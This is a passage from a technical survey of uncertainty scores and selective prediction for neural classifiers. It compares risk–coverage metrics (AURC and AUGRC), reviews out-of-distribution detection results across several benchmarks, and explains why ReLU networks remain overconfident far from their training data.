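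**AUROC**, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used in their tests, is the probability that a score correctly orders a random pair made up of one member from each of two groups. For failure AUROC, each pair contains a wrong answer and a correct one. In the example, 15 of the 21 such pairs are in the right order, so the failure AUROC is 0.71. For out-of-distribution detection AUROC, each pair contains an unfamiliar input and a familiar one, whether or not the model classifies the familiar one correctly.

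A model can detect out-of-distribution inputs well but its own misclassifications badly, or the reverse. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two classifiers on CIFAR-100, one of them with CutMix, a method that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix classifier was better at telling MNIST digits from CIFAR-100 photographs, but it had a worse area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) on the photographs.

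### How unfamiliar inputs enter the curve

When a test mixes digits with letters, every answer to a letter counts as an error. If the model classifies every digit correctly and letters make up a share π of the test set, the error rate at full coverage is π, whichever score is used.

A perfect score ranks every digit ahead of every letter. Up to a coverage of 1 − π the model answers only digits and makes no errors. At a higher coverage c, the letters it has answered make up c − (1 − π) of the test set, so

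- selective risk: 1 − (1 − π)/c
- generalized risk: c − (1 − π)

Integrating each from c = 1 − π to c = 1 gives the lowest possible areas:

- perfect AURC = π + (1 − π)·ln(1 − π)
- perfect AUGRC = π²/2

The first is Geifman and colleagues' formula, with π as the error rate. With a random ordering, the selective risk is π at every coverage c and the generalized risk is πc, so the areas under the two curves are π and π/2.

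| Share of letters | AURC, perfect | AURC, random | AUGRC, perfect | AUGRC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.5 | 15.3% | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| π = 0.1 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |

An AURC of 16% is therefore almost perfect when half the inputs are letters but worse than random when a tenth are, so AURCs from tests with different mixes are not comparable. If the model also misreads some digits, the overall error rate r replaces π in all four formulas. With half letters and 1% of the digits misread, the perfect AURC rises from 15.3% to 15.7%.

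Li, Sha and colleagues remove the part of this minimum that comes from unfamiliar inputs by measuring coverage on familiar inputs alone, while still counting every answered unfamiliar input as an error. A perfect score ranks every digit ahead of every letter, so the model reaches full coverage without answering any letters. If the model reads every digit correctly, the area is zero for a perfect score and still π for a random ordering.

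The AUROC for digits against letters does not depend on π at all. It is also closely tied to AUGRC, because if all the digits are read correctly,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·π·(1 − π) + π²/2

For a fixed mix, the two metrics therefore rank scores in the same order.

### The 12.5% in the digits-and-letters test

Petersen and colleagues mixed digits and letters in equal numbers, so π is 0.5. Their curve plots selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs, as the predictor answers a growing share of the inputs, starting with those it is most certain about. By that definition, a predictor that classifies every digit correctly and is less certain about every letter than about any digit has an area under the curve of 15.3%. They report 12.5% and do not explain the difference.

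The paper's areas seem unlikely to all be AUGRC values, even though 12.5% is the perfect AUGRC. They range from 18.3% to 32.0%, and a random ordering has an AUGRC of 25%. To have an AUGRC of 32.0%, a score would have to rate the letter as more certain than the digit in about 78% of pairs. An AURC of 32.0% would be unremarkable, since it lies between the perfect value of 15.3% and the random value of 50%.

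Another possible explanation is that the curve was approximated with a straight line. The perfect curve stays at zero risk up to a coverage of 0.5 and reaches a risk of 0.5 at full coverage. Joining those two points with a straight line gives a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The true curve lies above this line. At a coverage of 0.75, for example, a third of the answered inputs are letters, while the line gives a quarter.

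If the other areas are ordinary AURC values, the comparison between scores doesn't change, but the best score's area is 3.0 percentage points above the minimum possible instead of 5.8.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average because it covers only the inputs that the model answers. It tells a patient how likely an automated diagnosis they have received is to be wrong, but an evaluation of the whole system should also cover the inputs it rejects. They therefore use the generalized risk, which is the probability that the model answers an input and gets it wrong. They call such an error a silent failure.

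The choice affects how much each error counts. An error in place t adds 1/k to the selective risk for every k from t to N, so its total contribution to AURC is

(1/N)·(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

In a test of 20,000 images, an error on the most certain image adds about 15 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking. For AUGRC, an error's contribution falls linearly with rank, so an error on the most certain image adds only twice as much as one in the middle.

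Traub and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three rankings of 20 predictions. The same effects appear with ten:

| Places of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 30.3% | 10.0% |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 14.9% | 10.0% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 25.9% | 16.5% |

The first two rankings have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The third ranking has worse accuracy and failure AUROC than the first, yet its AURC is better. Traub and colleagues require a metric to improve when either accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same. AURC violates this requirement if ranking quality is measured by failure AUROC.

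On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC than another but a worse AURC, because of a few of its 446 errors. Only four of those errors were among the most certain 27% of images, and those four images were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore be especially sensitive to mistakes in the test labels.

Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy, although researchers often use it to measure ranking alone. A random ordering has an excess of −(1 − r)·ln(1 − r), where r is the classifier's error rate. That is 9.5% for an error rate of 10% and 25.0% for an error rate of 30%, although both orderings are equally useless. For a given classifier, excess AURC differs from AURC only by a constant, so it gives confident errors the same large weight as AURC does.

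AUGRC depends on accuracy and ranking in a simpler way. With accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Improving either quantity always lowers the result. It also has a direct meaning. If we draw two test inputs at random, AUGRC is the probability that the model gets the first one wrong and is more certain about it than about the second. (Traub and colleagues describe the event without regard to the order of the draw, which has twice this probability.)

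In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. However, when several scores share one classifier, accuracy is fixed and AUGRC gives the same ranking as the failure AUROC. AUGRC has an advantage over AUROC only when the classifiers also differ.

### Replies and later results

Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC because AUGRC gives less weight to low coverage, the region they care about. They study classifiers that flag malicious Android apps, where a confident error goes through without review at almost any threshold. The table above supports their view. With the second ranking, the classifier can answer four inputs without an error, whereas with the first its most certain answer is wrong, yet AUGRC scores the two rankings equally. In their tests, the two metrics ordered the methods similarly,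 with a rank correlation of 0.91. They accept that excess AURC still depends on accuracy, and report it next to a separate measure of detection performance.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive what AURC measures on the whole population instead of a test set. Let G(x) be the share of inputs about which the model is no more certain than it is about x. Then

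AURC = E[−ln(1 − G(x)) · ℓ]

where ℓ is the loss, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with some errors counted more and others less. An input in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one that ranks above 99% of the others has a weight of 4.6. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is G(x) itself, which never exceeds 1. The dispute is therefore about how steeply the weight of an error should rise with the model's certainty. A steep rise makes sense for a system that will answer only its most certain inputs, provided that the test labels are reliable.

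Zhou and colleagues also show that the usual estimate of AURC from a finite test set is biased in general, though it approaches the population value as the set grows. A single confident error can matter in a small test set. With 917 images, an error on the most confident prediction adds 0.8 percentage points to AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which uses a dataset of that size, reports AURC for each split and for the whole dataset.

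*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) treats AURC as a training loss and notes that AURC's weights resemble those of the inverse focal loss, which gives confident examples more influence.

A different objection applies to both AURC and AUGRC. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that a metric computed only from the order of right and wrong answers cannot distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones. Swapping a harmless confident error with a dangerous uncertain one leaves every such metric unchanged. One system can therefore score better than another on AURC while giving less valuable answers. Both metrics can use a loss that reflects the harm of each error instead of a 0–1 loss, but someone then has to decide, for instance, whether reading a K as a 4 is worse than reading a 9 as a 4.

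### Low risk and the area under the whole curve

An engineer who needs an error rate of 1% will use only the part of the curve below 1%, but AURC and AUGRC average over the whole curve. If half the test inputs are letters, all the area under a perfect curve comes from coverages above 0.5, where the model has to classify letters.

Suppose a test has 10,000 digits and 10,000 letters, the model reads every digit correctly, and two scores rank the inputs. Score A ranks 110 letters first, then all the digits, then the remaining letters, which could happen if those 110 letters looked exactly like a zero or a one. Score B ranks 6,000 digits first, then an even mixture of the remaining 4,000 digits and 4,000 letters, then the other 6,000 letters.

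| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, digits against letters | 0.989 | 0.920 |
| AURC | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| AUGRC | 12.8% | 14.5% |
| Coverage at 1% risk | 0% | 30.6% |

Score A is better on all three summary measures, but it does not meet the target at any coverage. Its lowest selective risk is 110 errors in 10,110 answers, or 1.09%. Score B meets the target on 30.6% of the inputs.

The result also depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test. If only one input in a hundred were a letter, a model using score A to decide when to abstain could answer all the digits with an error rate of about 0.01%. Coverage at a fixed risk is therefore informative only if the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test is roughly what the model will meet in use.

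Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found a similar reversal with real networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

They also describe two imaginary models that predict stock prices. The first is right 95% of the time and equally certain of every prediction. The second is right only 40% of the time, but is always more certain of its right predictions than its wrong ones. The first model scores better on both measures, with an AURC of 5% against 23% and an AUGRC of 2.5% against 18%, because its high accuracy outweighs its useless ranking. Yet only the second model lets an investor avoid every loss, by acting only on the 40% of predictions it is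 most certain about.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures how often a model misses cases from critical classes. It notes that a method that is best between 50% and 70% coverage can have a good area under the curve even if it does worse at 80%, as happened in one of its experiments.

One remedy is to restrict the area to the coverages that matter, as Galil and colleagues suggest for AURC and Traub and colleagues for AUGRC. Another is to report several points on the curve, as *ShiftGuard* does by giving the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. When the permitted risk is known in advance, Galil and colleagues regard coverage at that risk as the most natural metric. However, it depends on fewer answers than the area under the whole curve. At 1% risk and 30% coverage, a model tested on 1,000 inputs answers 300 and gets about three wrong, so one error more or fewer can noticeably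 change the coverage.

All of these metrics also assume that the engineer can find the right threshold, but a deployed system has to use one chosen on earlier data. Li, Sha and colleagues measured the difference for a pair of thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors. They chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 and applied them to CIFAR-100 mixed with MNIST. The F1 score was 26.0%, compared with 31.9% for the best thresholds in hindsight. This score combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of familiar inputs answered correctly.

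## What tests on unfamiliar inputs have found

The digits-and-letters test directly evaluates propagated variance on unfamiliar inputs. Other researchers have tested related scores, such as the variance of an ensemble, on medical scans, aerial photographs and everyday objects. Their results are relevant to how far the digits-and-letters result might generalize.

### Digits and letters

Petersen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, with two hidden layers of 64 and 128 channels, on MNIST digits and tested it on an equal mix of new digits and EMNIST letters. They computed the variances by putting Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on every pixel (black is 0 and white is 1) and propagating it through the network by linearization.

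Petersen and colleagues compared five scores on networks with ordinary softmax training. Softmax entropy needs no propagation. Orthonormal certificates test whether an image produces internal network features in directions where the training digits produce none. The Dirichlet score is the entropy of class probabilities computed from the propagated means and variances. The other two scores are entropies of the pairwise probabilities, one under Gaussian noise and the other under Cauchy noise. They then trained new networks with the pairwise Gaussian loss, which uses the propagated variance, and tested three of the scores again.

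The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve in percent, with the standard deviation over ten runs. Lower is better.

| Score | Ordinary training | Training with propagated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 21.4 ± 0.6 | 20.6 ± 0.4 |
| Orthonormal certificates | 24.2 ± 0.9 | not tested |
| Dirichlet | 32.0 ± 1.2 | not tested |
| Pairwise Gaussian | 20.4 ± 0.9 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Pairwise Cauchy | 19.2 ± 1.0 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |

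If these are ordinary AURC values, the lowest possible area is about 15.3%. Softmax entropy on an ordinary network is then 6.1 percentage points above the minimum, and the best combination is 3.0 points above it, so propagation removes about half of the avoidable area. Most of the improvement comes from changing the score. Switching from softmax entropy to the Cauchy score on an ordinary network lowers the area by 2.2 points, while changing only the training lowers it by 0.8 points.

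On ordinary networks, softmax entropy and the pairwise Gaussian score differ by 1.0 point, about the same as the standard deviation between runs. But the scores are averages over ten runs, which vary less than single runs. If the runs are independent, the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real but small.

It is less clear why the Cauchy score does better than the Gaussian one. There is no reason to expect Cauchy noise in MNIST images, and both scores use the same logits and Jacobian. Rounding may explain the difference. In single precision, which neural networks usually use, Gaussian probabilities round to 1 once the margin exceeds about 5.4 standard deviations, so clear digits and confidently misread letters could get the same score.

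Gast and Roth designed the Dirichlet score for networks trained with moment matching, so its poor result is not a fair measure of the method. Petersen and colleagues also trained networks with moment matching, using σ = 0.01. The pairwise scores again did better than the Dirichlet score, and the best area was 19.0% (standard deviation 1.0), close to the result for the pairwise Gaussian loss.

Training with propagated variance also makes the network more robust to small changes in a digit. In a separate MNIST test, an attacker could alter each pixel by up to 16/255. Networks with ordinary training classified 14% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 85% for networks trained with full covariances and the pairwise Gaussian loss. This result fits the earlier argument that the loss flattens the network's function around the training digits, but it does not show how steep the function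 is around letters.

### How far the digits-and-letters result reaches

The test does not show how much the variance contributes, because a pairwise score also depends on the margin. Softmax entropy is an imperfect control because it differs from the pairwise entropy in more than the variance. A better control would compute the pairwise entropy with the same covariance matrix for every image. If that score also reached 20.4%, the propagated variance would have added nothing on ordinary networks.

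The value of σ was a setting, not a measurement of noise in the images, and changing it can change a ranking by pairwise entropy. Anyone applying the method to another dataset would have to choose σ without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

The comparison also leaves out two obvious alternatives, ensembles and feature distances. Ensembles measure how much separately trained networks disagree, while feature distances compare the network's internal features for a new image with those of the training images. Orthonormal certificates also use internal features, but Petersen and colleagues suggest that digits and letters may leave the same directions empty, which would make the certificates ineffective here.

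This test uses only one pair of small, clean datasets, and half the inputs are unfamiliar. A deployed digit reader would probably receive far fewer letters, and a different mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can reverse the order of two scores at a given error rate (see the previous section).

### Regression on shifted images

The 2023 benchmark *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* tested variance under a wider range of changes. In it, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön trained networks to predict one number from a small image, such as the number of cells in a microscope picture or the volume of a heart chamber in an ultrasound frame. They used twelve datasets, six synthetic and six real. Each network gave an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and it did so on held-out images like those used in training.

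In their main comparison, Gustafsson and colleagues used a learned variance rather than a propagated one. The network has a second output, learned from the training data, that predicts the variance of its own error. They compared this score with feature density. To compute the density, they ran the training images through the network, took the 512 internal features of each one, and fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to them. A new image with a low density under this mixture is unlike the training images. For both scores, they set the threshold so that the network would answer about 95% of familiar images.

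The table shows how many intervals contained the true value on six of the datasets and, in brackets, the share of images answered.

| Test images | No rejection | Rejection by variance | Rejection by feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer cells than in training | 54% | 69% (69%) | 89% (54%) |
| Cell counts inside a gap in the training range | 66% | 65% (97%) | 89% (49%) |
| Hearts before contraction, after training on contracted ones | 73% | 75% (69%) | 75% (71%) |
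| Skin lesions from Australia, after training on Austrian ones | 80% | 80% (78%) | 82% (85%) |
| Tissue samples from another institution | 59% | 59% (99.9%) | 60% (91%) |
| Buildings in rural Austria, after training on US cities | 70% | 73% (71%) | 77% (65%) |

The second row shows the clearest failure of the variance rule. The training images had fewer than 50 or more than 150 cells, and the test images had from 1 to 200. The variance rule rejected less than 3% of these test images, compared with about 4% when the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. The network's predicted variance was therefore no higher for counts absent from training. The feature density rule rejected about half the images, and the intervals on the rest were almost as reliable as intended.

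Ensemble variance is closer to weight uncertainty, because it measures disagreement between networks that all fit the training data. Gustafsson and colleagues also used the variance of a five-network ensemble as a score. When the test included chair angles outside the training range, rejecting by ensemble variance raised the share of correct intervals from 62% to 75%. In the cell-count gap, it lowered the share from 71% to 68%. It also lowered the share on three of the six real datasets, while rejecting between 13% and 31% of their images.

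Feature density was much better on the synthetic datasets but only slightly better on the real ones. Averaged over the six real datasets, it raised the share of correct intervals by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the network's own variance. On the heart images, it rejected 29% of the test set and raised the share by about two points. Gustafsson and colleagues do not settle why, but suggest that real images may need a better model of which inputs are familiar.

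These numbers understate the benefit of rejecting high-variance images because they don't measure how close the remaining predictions are to the truth. An interval's width grows with the predicted standard deviation, so rejecting these images removes the widest intervals. If the variances were accurate, the remaining intervals would contain the true value no more often than before, even though the remaining predictions were closer to it. The benchmark therefore shows that rejecting by variance leaves many overconfident predictions, but not how well variance ranks the size of the errors.

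### Images of random pixels

Pugnana and colleagues tried a more extreme change in their 2024 comparison of selective classifiers. They took networks trained on 20 image datasets and gave them images in which every pixel was random. An ideal classifier would reject all these images, whatever its threshold. None of the 16 methods suitable for the test rejected every random image on every dataset.

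The best method, an ensemble that abstains when the entropy of its networks' outputs is high, still accepted 22% of the random images on average. It accepted 46% of the random ones when its threshold was intended to let it answer 99% of familiar images, and 15% when the target was 70%. The second-best method, which used the same kind of ensemble but averaged the top softmax probabilities, accepted 35% on average.

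A small share of such images can noticeably raise the error rate. Suppose one input in a hundred is random noise, and a classifier answers 99% of its familiar inputs and 46% of the noise. Noise then accounts for about 0.47% of its answers, all of them wrong. That is nearly the whole 0.5% error rate that Wieczorek and colleagues allowed when they compared methods on familiar inputs.

The results also varied widely between datasets. For networks trained on house numbers, most methods rejected almost all the noise at target coverages of 90% or less, but for networks trained on microscope images of tissue, most accepted almost all of it at every target. Only two methods rejected all the noise there: the ensemble with the entropy score and a method that trains a second network to predict the classifier's loss.

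Both of those methods did comparatively badly on familiar images. The loss-predicting method was among the worst in average error rate, and the ensemble with the entropy score was significantly worse than the leading methods for at least one target coverage. The ensemble with averaged softmax probabilities always ranked first on familiar images, although it accepted more noise. Testing only on familiar images would have favoured a score that is worse at rejecting noise.

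None of these methods propagates variance. An ensemble's entropy also rises when its networks agree that an image is ambiguous, so the result cannot be attributed to disagreement alone.

### Detecting a change and avoiding errors

In the digits-and-letters test, the classifier's answer to every unfamiliar input is wrong, so abstaining works almost perfectly if it uses a score that detects letters perfectly. In many other settings, a classifier gets most unfamiliar inputs right. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied such a case with fetal ultrasound scans in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*.

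Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on the same scans for four tasks. The task that mattered in practice was recognizing which part of the body a scan showed (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax). The other three were identifying the scanner, the type of image and the mother's weight group. The researchers used eight ways of measuring uncertainty, including softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, a network with several output layers that serves as an ensemble but takes less compute, and two methods based on feature density. They trained each combination of task and method from five random starting points, for a total of 160 networks.

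They then gave these networks scans from another hospital and from African clinics with less advanced equipment. The body-part classifiers were less accurate on the scans from the other hospital, and even less accurate on the African ones. For almost every measure of uncertainty, the scanner classifiers had the highest AUROC for detecting both changes. This makes sense, because a network that has learned to tell scanners apart must respond to texture and noise.

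Wong and colleagues next used each network's uncertainty to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain. On both sets of scans, uncertainty from the body-part classifiers themselves now generally gave a larger area under the curve of accuracy against coverage than uncertainty from the scanner classifiers. Wong and colleagues suggest that a classifier need not fail on data from a different source.

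Detecting foreign scans and avoiding errors can require different uncertainty scores. For example, a classifier might misread 5 of 100 familiar scans and 20 of 100 foreign ones. A score that ranks every foreign scan as more uncertain than every familiar one has an AUROC of 100% for detecting foreign scans. If the classifier answers only the more certain half, it answers all the familiar scans and gets 5% of them wrong. Another score might rank the 25 misread scans as the most uncertain and order the rest at random. The classifier could then answer 175 scans without error, but the score's AUROC for detecting foreign scans would be 57.5%, little better than guessing.

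The type of change also mattered. When the unfamiliar scans showed other parts of the body, the body-part classifiers were by far the best detectors on scans from the original source, while the scanner classifiers were slightly better on scans from the other hospital. As with the letter K, no answer can be correct for a scan of an unknown body part, and here the classifier's own uncertainty was competitive.

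The study varied the task that the uncertainty came from, so it does not establish whether variance is better or worse than feature density. It does show that a high AUROC is weak evidence for a good abstention rule when the classifier can still classify many of the unfamiliar inputs correctly. Propagated variance at least comes from the same classifier whose errors the abstention rule is meant to avoid.

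### Comparisons with logits and feature distances

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares scores based on disagreement between networks with scores based on logits or distances. Raina and Schmah learned a distribution over the weights and drew 500 networks from it for each prediction. One of their scores is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

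Mutual information, like the variance, is high only when the sampled networks disagree. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives 10% and 90%, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both networks give 50% and 50%, the mutual information is zero, although the averaged prediction is the same.

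Raina and Schmah trained on at most 5,000 images because they were interested in applications with little data. The networks trained on MNIST had to detect clothing, typeface letters and characters from other scripts as unfamiliar. Those trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect house numbers, textures, scenes and the related photographs of CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC in percent for networks trained on 5,000 images, averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets for each training set.

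| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 79.4 | 90.5 |
| Largest logit, ordinary network | 76.1 | 90.7 |
| Mutual information | 95.3 | 68.7 |
| Entropy of the averaged softmax | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Largest averaged logit | 96.4 | 92.6 |

On MNIST, mutual information was far better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. It was also better than the distance from an image's logits to those of its nearest training images, which had an AUROC of 92.5% with averaged logits. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was far worse than softmax entropy, and for textures its AUROC was 56%, close to guessing. One difference is that the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, with a prior centred on those weights.

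The averaged predictions did well on both datasets, so a distribution over the weights can help with unfamiliar inputs even when the disagreement itself is a poor score. Calibrated Variance Propagation also relies on an averaged softmax. However, some of the gain on MNIST may come from the Bayesian networks being trained differently. With 5,000 training images, they classified 97.9% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary networks. With 500 images, the figures were 92.6% and 84.2%.

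In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained five ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed ensemble variance by summing the variance of each class's softmax probability across the networks. The unfamiliar images were house numbers, photographs from 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, and Gaussian noise. The average AUROC was 88.3% for ensemble variance, 88.7% for ODIN and 89.7% for the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. ODIN is a softmax score that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input.

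On this benchmark, variance ranks just below a softmax score and a feature distance, although it takes five networks to compute. The gaps are small enough that a different choice of unfamiliar images might change the order. Ray's method, which combines features from two depths of the network, reached 94.8%, but part of it was trained on 5,000 house-number images. House numbers are also one of the three test sets, so that result is not comparable with the others.

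The ranking can also depend on the network's design. *CORE* (2026) reports that the performance of feature-based detectors varies more between convolutional networks and transformers than that of any other kind of detector. One reason it gives is that in a space with many dimensions, a few training images can be the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other images, so an unfamiliar image may appear close to the training data. The advantage of feature distance in Ray's test might therefore not carry over to a transformer.

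Variance does not rank consistently across these results. The tests also measured disagreement by running several networks, whereas propagation approximates it without those runs. If the exact disagreement is uninformative, as it nearly was for textures in Raina and Schmah's test, a more accurate approximation will not improve detection.

### Uncertainty in the detector itself

A feature distance has an uncertainty of its own, because it depends on which training images happened to be available. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by resampling the reference images 200 times and recording how much the distance for each new input changed. For a simple detector that uses the distance to the nearest class average, the standard deviation is approximately

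σ_u / √n

where n is the number of reference images in the nearest class and σ_u is the spread of that class in the direction of the new input. (Their full formula adds a term for detectors that also use the average of all classes.) In the skin-image collection DermaMNIST, the classes had between 80 and 4,693 reference images. With equal spread, the distance to the smallest class would be about 7.7 times as unstable as the distance to the largest.

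Lee and Kang compared this instability with eleven common detection scores on CIFAR-100 and the 1,000-class ImageNet. Nine of the scores, including the feature distances and the logit scores, tended to be higher where the instability was lower. Very unfamiliar images lay in directions in which the training classes vary little, so their distances were large but stable. The other two scores, which estimate local spread, rose with the instability.

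Lee and Kang conclude that abstaining on the inputs with the highest scores can be worse than abstaining at random. Their conclusion is about which of the detector's decisions would change with other reference images, not which of the classifier's answers are wrong. For example, a letter far from every digit may get a large distance that barely changes with the reference images, but a digit classifier should still abstain on it.

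## Why variance can be low on unfamiliar inputs

Even the exact variance can be low on an input unlike anything in the training data. This is clearest for inputs very far from the data, where the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes causes the low variance.

### Input noise far from the data

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine in each one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to work out what happens along a ray, which consists of the inputs αx for one fixed x and ever larger α. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore never returns to it, and because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.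 In that last region the logits are

f(αx) = αVx + a

where the matrix V and the vector a stay the same however large α becomes. V is the network's Jacobian.

The gap between the fastest-growing logit and any other then grows in proportion to α, so the top softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided no two rows of V are identical. If two rows were identical, the gap between the logits of those classes would never change.

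Fixed input noise does not prevent this. Under linearization, the logits have covariance VΣVᵀ, which does not depend on α, so a threshold on the raw variance gives the same decision for every input in the last region. A pairwise probability is even less useful there. It depends on the margin divided by the standard deviation, and it tends to 1 because the margin grows while the standard deviation stays constant.

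In the network worked by hand earlier, the input (t, t) gives hidden values of 2t and t and outputs of 3t and t, so the margin is 2t. Both hidden units are active for every positive t, so with σ = 1 the standard deviation of the margin is always 2, and the Gaussian probability that the top class wins is Φ(t). This probability is 0.84 at t = 1 and 0.9999997 at t = 5. The Cauchy probability rises more slowly, from 0.65 at t = 1 to 0.88 at t = 5 and 0.99 at t = 50, but it also approaches 1. At t = 5 the noise switches off a hidden unit in fewer than one draw in a million, so Monte Carlo sampling would give practically the same answer, which means that linearization does not cause the high confidence.

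Pixels have a maximum value, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested whether this matters by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images by an increasing factor until an ordinary classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the pixels back into the permitted range, the classifier's confidence was still above 95% for more than 98% of the images.

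If a network has no biases, the whole ray lies in one region, so the argument also applies to ordinary images. Doubling the brightness of a faint letter K doubles its margin and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. A pairwise probability of 0.84 therefore rises to 0.98.

Other inputs have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow, as when time increases while a patient's other measurements stay fixed. The fixed inputs act like extra biases in the first layer, so the same proof applies. The paper reports that its models reach their limiting behaviour within a few years beyond the observed times.

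A range check is a simple remedy for inputs like these. In *Implicit Variational Inference*, Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues (2020) suggest rejecting any input outside a box around the training data and using the model's uncertainty only for inputs inside it. This would reject a year too far beyond the training data, but most letters would pass because their pixel values lie in the same range as those of digits.

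### Weight uncertainty far from the data

When the weights are uncertain, the standard deviation grows along the ray as well. If the worked network has no input noise and its four last-layer weights are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, each logit has variance 0.25·((2t)² + t²) = 1.25t². The gap then has variance 2.5t² and a standard deviation of 1.58t. The margin is 2t, so its ratio to the standard deviation is 1.26 for every t, and the probability that the top class wins is always Φ(1.26), or 0.90.

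| t | Margin | Gaussian input noise | Cauchy input noise | Last-layer weight uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a general result of this kind for classifiers with two classes. If the last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, the confidence far along any ray is at most

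S( ‖μ‖ / √(λ_min·π/8) ), with S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of μ, and λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix, is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. A similar bound holds if all the layers are uncertain and the network is linearized in its weights. Both bounds concern the averaged softmax, which the proof replaces with a standard approximation.

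The bound keeps the confidence below 1, but the confidence can still be high. For the worked network, the bound is 0.989 and the actual limit is 0.90. When a network has no biases, the averaged softmax also approaches its limit from below, so confidence increases with distance along a ray. In the example, it rises from about 0.80 at t = 1 towards 0.90.

Extra training data can raise the limit further. If four times as many examples halved the weights' standard deviations, as in IVON's formula, the constant probability in the example would rise from 0.90 to 0.994, even if none of the new examples were near the ray. Detection need not get worse, because predictions on familiar inputs also become more certain. In Raina and Schmah's MNIST experiments, the average AUROC of mutual information rose from 86.7% with 500 training images to 95.3% with 5,000.

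Kristiadi and colleagues had mixed results on noise images with every pixel multiplied by 2,000. They used Laplace approximations and chose the prior variance partly to make confidence low on unscaled noise images. On CIFAR-10, treating only the last layer as uncertain reduced the average confidence on the scaled noise from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST, the same method left the average confidence at 99.9%, and the AUROC for separating the noise from digits was under 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Treating all layers as uncertain and keeping some of the correlations between weights reduced that confidence to 55.6%. On EMNIST letters, which are much more like MNIST digits than the noise is, the last-layer method raised the AUROC only from 89.2% to 92.0%, and the all-layer version reached 89.6%.

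### Making the variance grow faster than the margin

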